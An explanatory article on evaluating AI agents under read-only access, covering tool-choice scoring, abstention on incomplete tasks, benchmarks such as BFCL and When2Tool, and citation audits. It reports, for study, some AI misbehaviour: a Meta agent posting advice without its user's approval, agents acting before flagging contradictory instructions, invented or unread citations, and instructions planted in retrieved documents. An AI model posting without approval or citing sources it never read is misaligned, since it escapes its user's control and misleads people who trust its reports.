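# Testing AI agents with read-only access: tool choice, missing information and citations

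## What a read-only trial is and what it records

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and calls software tools over several steps to complete a task. It might search a company's database, open two documents, compare them and write an answer. In a read-only trial, an organisation lets an agent retrieve data, but the connected systems reject any attempt to change it. Staff or testers ask the agent questions, and the organisation records everything the agent retrieves and every answer it gives.

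Snowflake, a cloud database company, reports that many early users of its controls for agents started with a built-in read-only setting, watched how their agents behaved, and then wrote more tailored rules. Snowflake is describing its own customers and gives no counts. Starting with read-only access lets an organisation study many of an agent's mistakes without any of them changing its data. The trial can show whether the agent picks the right tools, notices when information is missing, and cites sources that support what it writes.

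### One request, step by step

In this invented example, a company sets up an assistant to answer staff questions about supplier invoices. The assistant's four tools retrieve invoices, contracts, supplier records and passages of the payment policy. An employee asks, "What is the last day we can pay invoice 4471 without being late?"

The program that runs the model, called a harness, sends it the question, standing instructions and a description of each tool. The model can reach the database only through tool calls, which are requests that give a tool's name and arguments. It first calls `get_invoice` with the number 4471, and the harness runs the request and returns the result. The invoice arrived on Monday 2 March 2026 under contract C-208 and has no due date. The model therefore calls `get_contract` with C-208 and receives a clause requiring payment within 14 days of receipt, which makes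 the due date 16 March. It then searches the payment policy and finds a rule that the company sends payments only on Fridays. The model stops calling tools and writes its answer, Friday 13 March, citing the invoice, the contract clause and the policy.

The trace is the full record of a run: the messages, tool calls, tool results and final answer. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* also calls it a "transcript" or "trajectory". Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. So if the company running the trial rewrites its tool descriptions halfway through, the earlier traces come from a slightly different agent.

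Tool calls in real products look much like the invented ones. The database tool in Tiger Data's *Tiger MCP reference* takes the name of a database service and a query, and returns columns, rows and some details of the execution. By default it cuts a result off at 100 rows and flags that it has done so. That limit could easily mislead an invoice assistant. If someone asks for the year's spending with a supplier that sent 140 invoices, an agent that adds up the rows it received will report a total that omits 40 invoices but looks normal. The problem is visible only in the trace, where the tool result includes the flag.

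The question about invoice 4471 is a bounded task because it has a fixed purpose, a fixed list of tools and data, and an answer that someone can check. Anthropic's practical test for whether an answer can be checked is whether two experts in the field would independently reach the same pass or fail verdict. "When is this invoice due?" passes that test if the records are in order, but "Is this supplier giving us good value?" probably doesn't. A trial full of questions like the second would mostly measure disagreement among the graders.

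### Tools that look up, check and change

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated tasks for testing whether agents know when not to act, sorts tools into three kinds. Lookup tools retrieve data. Verify tools check a condition without changing anything, such as whether an invoice matches its purchase order. Commit tools make changes, such as sending an email, moving money or deleting a file. All four of the invoice assistant's tools are lookup tools.

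The benchmark's 42 simulated environments contain 541 tools, of which 246 look up information, 119 verify it and 176 commit changes. The lookup and verification tools, about two thirds of the total, could run under read-only access. A language model generated these environments, so the proportion is no guide to what a real finance department would find in its own software, but it suggests how much of an agent's work an organisation can observe before it permits any changes.

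Liu and colleagues also divide tasks into operational ones, which require the agent to change something, and informational ones, which require a report, a check or an analysis. An agent can properly finish only informational tasks in a read-only trial. For an operational task, a simple program can search the trace for the change that should or should not have happened. An informational task leaves no such change to find, so grading it requires reading what the agent wrote. Liu and colleagues use an LLM judge for this, which is a language model that grades another model's output against written criteria. The judge's own reliability needs checking against human graders.

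### Enforced limits and written instructions

An organisation can tell an agent not to change data, or it can block the agent from doing so. Tiger Data's *Best practices for AI agents* covers both. It suggests adding a line to the project notes that tells a coding agent to treat the production database as read-only and never run a command that changes it without explicit approval. Tiger Data claims only that such notes reduce mistakes. To enforce the restriction, the customer can switch on a mode in which the database server rejects writes, or connect the agent through a database account that can only read. The account's limits apply however the agent connects. Anthropic makes the same distinction for its coding agent, Claude Code, where written instructions influence what the model tries, but the software's permission rules determine what it can do.

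Only enforced read-only access counts here, and some features with "read-only" in their name fall short of it. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026), a standard for connecting agents to tools, allow a toolmaker to label a tool as read-only, but they class the label as a hint, so a tool that carries it can still delete files. Removing the writing tools from the agent's list is better, though MotherDuck's *Restricting to read-only access* advises developers to enforce the same list again when a call comes in. In Couchbase's *Read-Only Mode*, which is on by default, the connector between agent and database does not load the writing tools and also blocks queries that modify data. Even so, Couchbase calls it an extra layer of defence and tells customers who want strong guarantees to remove modification rights from the database user itself.

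A tester should also check which services the read-only setting covers. Tiger Data's read-only mode can cover every database service or only those with a production tag, and the company recommends the narrower setting for most work with agents. Under that setting, an agent can still alter development services, and it can copy a production service into a new development one and edit the copy. This may be a sensible way to work, but a trial run this way isn't read-only. Before the first run, the tester should log in with the agent's own credentials, try to change a harmless record and confirm that the attempt fails.

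How the system blocks a write also affects what the trial records. Buildkite, which sells software for building and testing code, lets customers choose read-only access when they connect an agent. That connection then has no tools for starting builds or retrying jobs, so the traces can't show whether the agent would have used them. If the write tool stays visible and the server refuses the call, the trace records the attempt. In simulations by Liu and colleagues, seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. A server that refused the call would have revealed the same behaviour without cancelling the flight.

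### What can go wrong when an agent only reads

Read-only access does not stop an agent from retrieving records it has no reason to see. Agents often work with the permissions of the person who uses them, and Snowflake argues that a role suited to a person is not suited to every action an agent takes on that person's behalf. Its sample configuration lets agents read widely but blocks the role that reveals unmasked personal data. Read-only access can also expose secrets. The read-only mode in Tiger Data's reference restricts eight tools, all of which change something. It does not restrict the tool that describes a database service, which returns the service's password if the agent sets an optional argument.

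The invoice assistant's traces could expose suppliers' bank details. The agent doesn't need these to answer a question about a due date, but if it fetches the whole supplier record, the account number ends up in the trace, where everyone who reviews the trial can read it. The traces need access controls at least as strict as those on the original records.

Reading also takes time and money. Tiger Data notes that agents sometimes pull large sets of results from a database and process them themselves, which is slow and exposes more data than the question needs. It advises users to ask for a single computed figure or limit the number of rows. The trace shows this kind of waste. For example, two agents may both answer "13 March", but one may make three calls and the other thirty. Anthropic recommends tracking the number of tool calls, the amount of text the model processes and the delay alongside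 the grades.

An attacker can also plant instructions in a document that the agent retrieves. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers explain that language models cannot reliably tell such instructions from a user's request.

Permissions do least to reduce the risk that somebody acts on an agent's wrong answer. An incident at Meta in March 2026 was a nearly pure example. According to The Information, an engineer used an in-house agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum, and the agent posted its advice there without the engineer's approval. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* reports that an employee then acted on the advice, and large amounts of data became visible to engineers who were not authorised to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours, and Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating. Meta confirmed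 the incident and maintained that no user data was mishandled. According to Futurism, its spokesperson also stressed that the agent itself had made no technical changes.

That agent could post to a forum, so its access was not strictly read-only. Blocking it from posting might have prevented the incident, but would not have helped if the engineer had read the same advice in a private window and followed it. Information Age reported that Meta concluded engineers should stay sceptical of what agents tell them.

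### Three behaviours and where to find them in the trace

Tool choice is the easiest of the three behaviours to locate. The tool calls show which tools the agent used and with what arguments, and a program can compare them with a list of what the task required. The comparison should not require an exact sequence of calls, because Anthropic found that such tests tend to fail agents that reached the right result by a route the designers hadn't thought of. In the invoice example, the agent has to read contract C-208, not another contract with the same supplier, but it can read the policy before or after the contract.

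To see whether the agent noticed missing information, a grader has to read the final answer together with the tool results, which show what information the agent had. The agent should abstain when it cannot properly complete the task as given, which means explicitly refusing or asking for clarification. Liu and colleagues do not count a run that stops partway as abstention. The grader also can't assume that the agent noticed a problem because it appeared in the trace. In Liu and colleagues' tasks where the agent could discover the problem only by using the tools, 74% of the failures to abstain happened after a tool result had already shown the problem.

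The grader checks whether the retrieved passage, recorded in the tool results, supports each cited statement in the final answer. The grader also needs the trace to detect citations to real documents that the agent never opened, which are a warning sign even when the statement is true.

The invented company writes 100 pairs of test tasks. Each pair has a complete task and an otherwise identical one that lacks one necessary item. In the incomplete task for invoice 4471, contract C-208 is on file but its payment clause is blank. In other pairs, the missing item is a detail in the question. For example, the question asks about "the March invoice" from a supplier that sent three. The company counts a pair as a success only if the agent finishes the complete task and abstains on the incomplete one.

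Whoever writes each pair has to search all four sources for another way to find the item missing from the twin. If the payment policy sets a default of 30 days for contracts that don't specify a term, for example, the task has a correct answer despite the blank clause, and an agent that abstains has made a mistake. Anthropic's test with two experts would probably catch a bad twin, because one of the two accountants would find the default and answer the question. For the complete tasks, Anthropic recommends keeping a reference solution, a known answer that passes every check, to prove that the task is solvable and the graders work.

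Now suppose the policy has no such default and the agent answers the defective twin with "Friday 27 March". It called the right tools and correctly cited the policy for the rule about Fridays. But it found no payment term in the contract and assumed 30 days, which is common. If the signed paper contract says 14 days, the company pays eleven days late. A grader who checked only the tool calls, or only that citation, would pass this run.

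## Controlled tests of tool choice

In a controlled test, the tester chooses the question, the data and the tools, and knows the right answer before the agent starts. The invoice company can run one with the 100 complete tasks from its pairs. The incomplete task in each pair tests whether the agent abstains, as do tasks for which no suitable tool exists.

### Five things a test can score

An agent can get the payment date for invoice 4471 wrong in at least five ways, and a tester can check for each one separately.

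| What the tester checks | A failure on invoice 4471 |
|---|---|
| Whether a call was needed | The agent calls nothing and answers that invoices are usually due in 30 days |
| Which tool | It searches the supplier record for a payment term that is only in the contract |
| Which arguments | It opens contract C-280 instead of C-208 |
| What order | It requests a contract before reading the invoice, so it has to guess the contract number |
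| Whether it used the result correctly | It reads "14 days from receipt" but counts from the date printed on the invoice |

Scoring each type of error separately helps a developer decide what to fix. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) breaks down the errors of three small models on 200 tasks that required several calls. The model trained on the ToolAce dataset made the wrong number of calls, usually too few, in 36% of the tasks, and got a tool name or argument wrong in 7%. The figures for the model trained on another dataset, APIGen, were 5.5% and 10%. Clearer descriptions of the arguments might help the APIGen model, but they would do little for the ToolAce model, whose main error is leaving out calls.

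The arguments in a tool call are also harder to grade than the decision to make the call. *PluginEval* (2026) scores the need for a call, the choice of tool and the arguments separately, and a judge sorts the errors by type. Three human reviewers who checked a sample of the judge's verdicts agreed with every verdict that a model had missed a call or made a needless one, but with only 88% to 93% of the verdicts on arguments. In an invoice trial, a program can reliably record whether the agent made a call, but a person should probably decide whether a search for "Acme" was as good as one for "Acme Ltd".

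When a model calls tools in the wrong order, it has often guessed a value it should have looked up first. *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025) describes tests that run every call and log its arguments and results. The most common failure was trying to use a value that the model had not yet obtained from an earlier call, much like the guessed contract number in the table.

The last row of the table matters because an agent can choose the right tool and still do worse than it would have without it. In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) let Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, decide when to use a calculator on word problems with large numbers. It called the calculator on 97% of the problems, so a tester who checked only tool choice would have rated it highly, but it solved 2% of them. When the researchers capped its calls at 20% of the problems and used its unaided answers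 for the rest, it solved 14%.

### Matching a call and running a call

A static test compares the model's call with an expected call, without running either. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025) uses this method in parts of its benchmark, which it describes as the standard one for tool calls. A program breaks each call into its parts, such as the tool's name and the value of each argument, and compares them. The comparison ignores differences in spacing, and the method scales to thousands of tools because nobody has to build working versions of them.

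An executable test runs the call and checks what the call returned or changed. This requires a working copy of the systems, but it lets the tester accept any call that produces the right result.

Static matching sometimes marks correct answers as wrong. *Switchcraft* (2026) lists correct calls that BFCL's checker rejected because their arguments had a nested structure, such as a list within a list. The expected answers can also be wrong. *Switchcraft* reports that some expected calls in ConFETTI, a set of 506 entries from conversations with tools, did not fit the conversation. GPT-5 flagged suspicious entries, and a human reviewer decided which ones to correct.

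Exact matching becomes less fair as the number of steps grows. The task for invoice 4471 has three valid sequences of steps, depending on when the agent searches the payment policy, and a test that accepts only one rejects the other two. If the supplier's record also lists its contracts, more sequences are valid.

Testers can ignore the order, as *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* (2026) does. Its selection score, called F1, combines the share of the agent's calls that were on the expected list (precision, P) with the share of the expected calls that the agent made (recall, R):

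F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

Suppose the agent makes the three expected calls for invoice 4471 and also looks up the supplier. Its precision is 3/4, its recall is 1 and its F1 is about 0.86, even if its answer is perfect. The score compares only tool names, so an agent that makes only the three expected calls but opens the wrong contract, C-280, gets 1.0.

A benchmark that runs the model's calls can still reject valid solutions if its scorer accepts only one. BFCL's multi-turn tasks, in which a scripted user makes a series of requests, run in a simulated environment. After each turn, the scorer compares the state of the environment and the values retrieved with those of a reference solution. In *Asking Earns Nothing*, Liu and Han (2026) explain that a model can satisfy the user and still fail because it used a different sequence of calls, wrote a value in another notation or finished some work a turn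 early. They also checked the reference solutions by hand and found 31 bad ones. They report that Bhat and colleagues audited four tool-calling leaderboards and found that human graders disagreed with the automatic scorers 18.5% of the time.

A read-only trial has no changed state to compare, so the invoice company could instead require that the final answer is 13 March and that the tool results in the trace include the 14-day clause and the rule about Fridays. The agent can take any route that meets both conditions, but it fails if it guesses the date without retrieving the clause and the rule.

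### Leaderboards and large tool sets

BFCL's fourth and current version adds tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to format, according to *BFCL-v4*, EvalScope's guide to running it. Liu and Han ran eight models on BFCL's 800 multi-turn tasks, half of which leave something out at one turn. In their runs, which are separate from the public leaderboard, OpenAI's gpt-5.4 passed 34.0% of the tasks and ranked fourth, behind open models with 27 billion and 9 billion parameters.

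Gpt-5.4's low official score doesn't show that it is poor at choosing tools. In a subset of the complete tasks, Liu and Han examined one turn per task where the user asked for a change. Gpt-5.4 attempted a change on 83.4% of those turns but passed only 39.1% of the tasks. Qwen3.6-27B, the best scorer on these tasks, attempted a change on 97.8% of the turns and passed 77.5% of the tasks. Gpt-5.4 was therefore less ready to act, but the two models differed far more in their official scores than in how often they attempted a change. The official score also depends on every other turn, where the matching rules are strict and the scripted user never answers a question. When Liu and Han added one line telling gpt-5.4 to act directly and not ask, its scores rose by 13.5 to 23.5 points, including on complete tasks.

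The software around the model can matter even more. Liu and Han cite work by Wang in which one model's score on the fourth version of BFCL rose from 0.00 to 0.96 when only the serving adapter, the layer that connects the model to the test, changed. A leaderboard position might help the invoice company draw up a shortlist of models, but the company can't use it to predict how well one of them will work inside its own harness.

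The tools in benchmarks also differ from those in real registries. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) compares BFCL with a random sample of servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol. In BFCL's raw data, 68.8% of the entries exactly repeat another tool's name and description, compared with 0.4% of the real tools. BFCL therefore covers fewer distinct tools than its size suggests, though the repetition is not necessarily a flaw, since many test questions can share a tool. Only 48.8% of the 400 sampled servers completed the opening exchange with the program that contacted them. A tester should therefore call every tool once by hand before the trial, to avoid mistaking a dead connection for a bad choice by the agent.

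*MCP-Atlas* (2026) is closer to what an agent would face in a large organisation. It has 1,000 tasks that people verified by hand, using 36 real servers with 220 tools in total. Each task includes plausible but wrong tools alongside the right ones, so the agent has to choose among tools with similar descriptions.

### When2Tool and needless calls

Most of these benchmarks focus on tasks that need a tool, so they provide little information about unnecessary calls. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduced a benchmark called When2Tool to study those calls. In When2Tool, a suitable tool is always available, and the model only has to decide whether to use it. The earlier *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tested a broader choice that included asking a follow-up question or admitting that the tools were inadequate.

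The benchmark has 2,700 test tasks in 18 simulated environments. Some tasks depend on calculation, from 20 + 20 to arithmetic with trillions. Others depend on knowledge, from the capital of France to facts about invented organisations that could not have been in any model's training data. A third group requires the model to follow a procedure, such as working out what a program prints. Each environment has easy, medium and hard tasks, and a program checks the answers. Each task is a single problem in 15 environments and a chain of three dependent steps in the other three.

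Sun and colleagues tested six open models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters, four from the Qwen3 family and two from Llama 3. They first tested the models without tools. On average, the models solved 69.4% of the easy tasks, 54.4% of the medium ones and 15.5% of the hard ones.

With tools available and no instruction about when to use them, the models made between about 2,100 and 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-problem tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on the 750 easy tasks, about two per task. Sun and colleagues conclude that models overuse tools by default. That seems right for the larger models, but the call counts don't separate needless calls from useful ones. One environment requires two calls to look up a fact. The smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B, solved only 37.0% of the easy tasks without tools, so many of its 864 calls on those tasks were probably justified.

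The researchers then tried to reduce the calls by changing the instructions. They also tested a version in which the model first had to reason about whether it needed a tool. The table shows the average change across the six models, compared with no instruction, with the researchers' own remedy, Probe&Prefill, in the last row.

| Method | Change in calls per task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
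|---|---|---|
| "Only if necessary" | −0.06 | −1.0 |
| "Expensive, use sparingly" | −0.46 | −8.4 |
| "Use sparingly", after reasoning | −1.00 | −19.7 |
| "Do not use any tools" | −0.71 | −28.7 |
| Probe&Prefill | −0.48 | −1.7 |

Telling a model to use tools only if necessary had almost no effect. Telling it to use them sparingly cut calls, but often the wrong ones. Each call saved lowered accuracy by about 31 points on hard tasks and 11 on easy tasks. This instruction reduced Qwen3 14B's calls from 2,211 to 1,020 and its accuracy from 93.7% to 77.3%. Qwen3 32B still made 451 calls when tools were banned outright.

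Reasoning first reduced some of the waste in the Qwen models, but it made the Llama models fail by writing that they would call a tool and then never producing a valid call. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%. These failures account for much of the average loss in the table, so the loss reflects problems with particular models more than with reasoning in general.

Sun and colleagues next tested whether a model's internal state contains information about whether it needs a tool. They recorded the numbers inside each model after it had read the question but before it wrote anything. They trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict from these numbers whether the model would fail without a tool. Given a random task that needs a tool and a random task that doesn't, the probe scores the first higher 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

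The probe works within each difficulty level, and one trained on three of the five single-problem environments in a category worked about as well when the test included the other two. These results suggest that the probe doesn't merely detect long numbers or invented names. The title's claim that agents "already know" still goes further than the evidence, because the probe shows that an outside program can extract the information, not that the model can use it.

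Probe&Prefill uses the probe's estimate of how likely a task is to need a tool. If the estimate is below a chosen threshold, the software begins the model's reply with a sentence stating that the model can solve the problem directly. Otherwise, the opening sentence states that the model needs a tool. The model writes the rest of the reply and can still choose differently. Tool calls fell by 38% on average. On a separate set of search tasks, they fell by up to 56% without a loss of accuracy.

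Probe&Prefill did worse on some models than its averages suggest. Llama 3.1 8B often did not follow the opening sentence and lost 9.8 points of accuracy, whereas the plain instruction to use tools sparingly raised its accuracy by 2.0 points while reducing calls. For Qwen3 32B, the plain instruction saved fewer calls but lost only half as much accuracy per call saved. Probe&Prefill also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which companies that rent a closed model usually don't have. Those companies would do well to test any instruction about tool use on hard tasks as well as easy ones.

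### Calls that make an answer worse

All six models are fairly small by current standards, but Wu and colleagues found a related problem in GPT-5.5. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, places and other entities, and an LLM judge scored the facts. Each model answered once without web search, once when required to search, and once when free to choose whether to search.

GPT-5.5 scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 when it had to search, and 0.85 when it could choose. Given the choice, it searched for 32% of the entities. If it had searched only where search improved the answer, it would have searched for 39% and scored 0.94. So it searched nearly the right number of times, but often for the wrong entities. The 0.94 is probably too high a target, because it takes the better of two scores for every entity, and some of the differences between them will be due to luck or errors by the judge.

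The results for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model, show that search can do harm. Search improved its descriptions of 44% of the 350 entities it had described poorly or only moderately well from memory, but worsened 32% of the 150 descriptions that were already good. Mistral 3.1 24B, by contrast, searched too little. It never chose to search and scored 0.70, compared with 0.83 when it had to. A test that penalised only needless searches would have rewarded Mistral for never searching.

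### How the number and wording of tools change the choice

An agent chooses tools largely from their descriptions, so small edits to a description can change its behaviour. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) reports how often three models called a tool under three wordings of its description. On one set of tasks, Phi-4 called it in 45%, 92% or 77% of runs, depending on the wording. Llama 3.1 8B was steadier, at 79%, 87% and 87%. For Qwen2.5 72B, the prompt mattered more. Its call rate varied by 99 percentage points across the original prompts, but did not vary once every prompt ended with the same sentence about the answer's format.

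The verb in a user's request can also affect whether the agent calls a tool. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) compares coding requests that are identical except for one word. Qwen3 8B often called a tool when asked to "write" a function, but could reply directly when asked to "discuss" it. Staff at the invoice company will phrase the same question in many ways, so the test tasks should vary the phrasing.

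Descriptions can also mislead an agent about what a tool can do. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tests the effect of empty praise, such as calling a weather tool "world-class". Adding several such phrases to a tool whose stated numeric limit was too small for the job raised how often one model chose it from 16% to 51%. Praise never increased the choice of tools that covered the wrong subject. The study recommends putting limits in structured fields, keeping the provider's sales text away from the agent and randomising the order of the tool list. An in-house team has little reason to praise its own tools, but a company that connects a vendor's tools should read their descriptions first.

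The effect of the number of tools is harder to determine. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) draws on research on document search to argue that showing an agent 58 tools at once, when it needs about four, barely narrows its choice. It also cites guidance from Anthropic that wrong choices are especially common among tools with similar names. But its calculation doesn't measure how well a model picks from the list. *MCPAgentBench* (2025) is more useful for this purpose because it mixes the correct tools into lists of, for example, 20 or 30 tools, some of them easy to confuse, so a tester can change the length of the list while keeping the task the same.

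The invoice company could do the same by running its 100 tasks with the assistant's four tools and again with 40. A good result with four tools is weak evidence of how the assistant will perform after other departments add theirs. The company could also test how finely to divide the tools. *MCP-GRANITE Benchmark* gives agents coarser or finer versions of the same tools and keeps everything else fixed. The company might similarly compare separate invoice and contract tools with one tool that returns both.

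*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures sensitivity to such changes by dividing the accuracy after a harmless change, such as renamed parameters or reordered fields, by the accuracy before it, and capping the result at 1. If renaming the parameters reduced the assistant's correct answers from 80 to 72, the score would be 0.9.

### Scoring the invoice assistant

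The company now runs its 100 complete tasks (all numbers in this example are illustrative). Ninety tasks need a tool, and the assistant's first call is right in 81 of them. In the other ten, the question contains every fact needed to answer it, as in "The contract allows 14 days from receipt and the invoice arrived on 2 March. When is it due?" The assistant makes a needless call in four of these ten.

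The company's definition of a needless call is stricter than When2Tool's, which depends on whether the model can answer correctly without the tool. A model might correctly guess that a contract allows 30 days, but the lookup is still necessary because the company wants a citation to the contract.

If the company scores only the tasks that need a tool, the assistant gets 90%, and the needless calls disappear from the result. Combining all 100 tasks gives 81 + 6 = 87 correct decisions, or 87%, which is not much better. Very different agents can get the same combined score:

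| Agent (illustrative) | Right first call, of 90 | No needless call, of 10 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's assistant | 81 | 6 | 87% |
| One that never makes a needless call | 77 | 10 | 87% |
| One that calls a tool every time | 87 | 0 | 87% |

The company should report two figures, 90% right first calls and 40% needless calls. *TOUMAII* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in a real model. After extra training, a small Granite model correctly called a relevant tool in 87.5% of BFCL cases, up from 81.25%. But when no tool suited the request, it correctly made no call in only 66% to 69% of cases, down from about 76%. An average weighted mostly towards the first kind of case could have shown this as an improvement.

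Ten tasks are too few to measure the rate of needless calls precisely. With four failures in ten, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 69%. If the company wrote 50 such tasks and saw 20 failures, the interval would run from about 28% to 54%.

The 90% may also overstate how well the agent chooses tools. Most of the questions quote an invoice number, so an agent that always called `get_invoice` first would make the right first call in most tasks without understanding any of them. The harder choices come later, when the agent has to find the right contract and recognise that the payment policy matters. For each of the 81 runs with a right first call, the company should also check that the agent retrieved every record the answer depends on and gave the correct date.

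## Audits of citations against their sources

An agent can retrieve the right records and reach the right date but still cite the wrong source for it. If the employee who asked about invoice 4471 checks the answer, they will probably do so by opening the cited contract. If it is the wrong contract, they waste time reading it, or, if they are in a hurry, trust the answer just because it has a link. A citation audit compares each citation in an agent's existing answers with its source.

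### Five checks on a citation

An auditor can run five checks, and it saves work to run them in this order:

1. The source exists. If the assistant cites contract C-802 and the company has no such contract, the audit of that citation can stop.
2. The source opens. A contract may be on file but locked, and a web page may have disappeared.
3. The source is on the subject. A contract with a different supplier is not.
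4. The source supports the statement. Contract C-208 covers payment terms, but it does not support "payment is due within 30 days".
5. The agent retrieved the source during the run, so the trace contains the tool call and its result.

A program can check whether a cited source exists and whether the agent retrieved and opened it. A person or an LLM judge has to read the source to judge whether it is on topic and supports the statement.

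A citation can pass the first four checks but fail the last, for example if the assistant correctly guesses the 14-day term and cites C-208 without opening it.

Even when an agent has retrieved a source, it may not have relied on it. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that a correct citation may not reflect the passage the model used. The invoice assistant might assume a 14-day term without using the contract, then cite the clause that happens to agree. The company can test for this by changing the clause from 14 days to 10 in a test copy of the contract and asking again. The due date moves to Thursday 12 March, so the right answer changes from Friday 13 March to Friday 6 March. An assistant that still answers 13 March and cites C-208 isn't using the clause. The company needs several runs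 of each version to be sure, because an agent's answers can vary even when the contract stays the same.

### Citation precision and citation recall

Two measures summarise an audit:

citation precision = citations whose source supports the statement / all citations

citation recall = statements with a supporting citation / all statements that need a source

Suppose the invoice assistant's answers contain 200 statements that need a source. It gives 180 of them one citation each, and human graders find that 153 of those citations support their statements. Precision is then 153/180, or 85%, and recall is 153/200, or 76.5%.

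Of the 47 unsupported statements, 20 have no citation and 27 have a bad one. The 27 bad citations are probably more dangerous, because a reader can see that a citation is missing but has to open the source to discover a bad one.

An assistant can get high precision by citing very little. If 200 statements needed a source and it cited only the 100 easiest, with 98 of those citations supporting their statements, its precision would be 98% and its recall 49%. Recall also depends on which statements the graders think need a source. For example, "the invoice has no due date" needs a citation, but "You asked about invoice 4471" does not. The company should write this rule down before grading starts.

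### References that do not exist

Models with access to web search still cite pages that appear never to have existed. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web addresses that ten commercial systems cited in answers to research questions. Two of the ten were deep research agents, which run many searches and write a long report with citations. When an address failed to open, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed the address as a real page that had since gone offline if the archive had a copy, and as invented if it didn't.

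Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the addresses did not open, and 3% to 13% counted as invented. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research agent had the highest rates, at 18.5% and 13.3%. For OpenAI's deep research agent, 10.1% of addresses failed but only 3.5% counted as invented, so about two thirds of its broken links had once been real. For four of OpenAI's simpler search models, none of the broken links had an archived copy, so all of them counted as invented. An agent that cites vanished pages needs a fresher search index, while one that invents addresses needs a rule that it can cite only pages it has opened.

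Rao and colleagues describe their figures for invented addresses as lower bounds, partly because they did not count pages that block automated visitors as broken. But a real page that disappeared before the archive copied it would count as invented, which would make the figures too high. The study's abstract gives 53,090 addresses for the ten systems, but the counts for the individual systems add up to 23,269. This discrepancy shouldn't affect the rates for each system.

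Broken links are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a link-checking tool and let them correct their own citations on 435 questions. The share of confirmed broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify another 10% to 20% of the links, mostly because of paywalls and blocked access. When the researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, most were live or blocked. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged.

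### Working links with unsupported facts

*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) compared links, subjects and facts in reports by 14 models. The researchers, who work at the accounting firm PwC, ran each model as a deep research agent. A conventional program, not a language model, extracted the citations from each report's formatting, so the same report always produces the same list. The program split each report into sentences and paired each sentence with its citations. When a citation came at the end of a passage, the program also attached it to all the uncited sentences before it.

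Each pair then went through three checks. Link Works tests whether the page returns any content. In Relevant Content, an LLM judge decides whether the page covers the same topic as the sentence. In Fact Check, a judge compares the facts, numbers and dates in the sentence with the page. The citation fails if the page contradicts or omits them, or if the judge is uncertain.

| Models | Runs that produced a cited report | Link works | On the subject | Facts supported |
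|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (5) | 83–97% | 97–99% | 84–96% | 52–77% |
| OpenAI (4) | 100% | 97–100% | 87–94% | 39–59% |
| Google (2) | 90–100% | 94–95% | 81–83% | 45–49% |
| Open models (3) | 17–40% | 81–100% | 61–69% | 24–51% |

The gap between working links and accurate citations was clearest for GPT-5.4. All its links worked and 93.7% led to a relevant page, but only 47.7% of its citations passed the fact check. Someone who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would greatly overestimate the accuracy of its citations. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best fact-check score, 76.8%, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 scored 54.2%, so a company that upgrades its model should repeat its citation audit.

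The rule for uncited sentences probably lowers all these scores. Suppose the invoice assistant writes, "The invoice arrived on 2 March. The contract allows 14 days," with a citation to C-208 at the end. The program would attach C-208 to both sentences, though a human reader would understand that it supports only the second. The first sentence would then fail because a contract doesn't record when an invoice arrived.

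### More tool calls and fewer supported facts

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. The table shows the share of citations that passed the fact check.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
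| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

As the number of calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score fell by 61.9 percentage points and Claude Opus 4.6's by 22.1. The abstract reports a drop of "approximately 42%", which is the average of these two drops in percentage points and isn't close to either one. The scores for links and subjects stayed above 92% throughout.

Onweller and colleagues attribute the fall to information overload, meaning that a model with more sources is more likely to mix up their facts. That's plausible, but an agent that searches more probably also writes a longer, more detailed report, and precise claims are easier to get wrong than general ones. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

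The size of the effect is also uncertain. Two models that behaved so differently give little basis for predicting how a third would behave. GPT-5.4 lost most of its points at the two ends of the range, and only 8.7 points between 10 and 100 calls. The study doesn't report how many questions or citations each setting included, and an agent limited to two calls can't cite much. A score of 78.6% could mean 11 citations out of 14, and 80.0% could mean 4 out of 5. In the main test, where the closed models made 73 to 211 tool calls, GPT-5.4 scored 47.7%. That is higher than any of its scores in the depth test at 10 or more calls.

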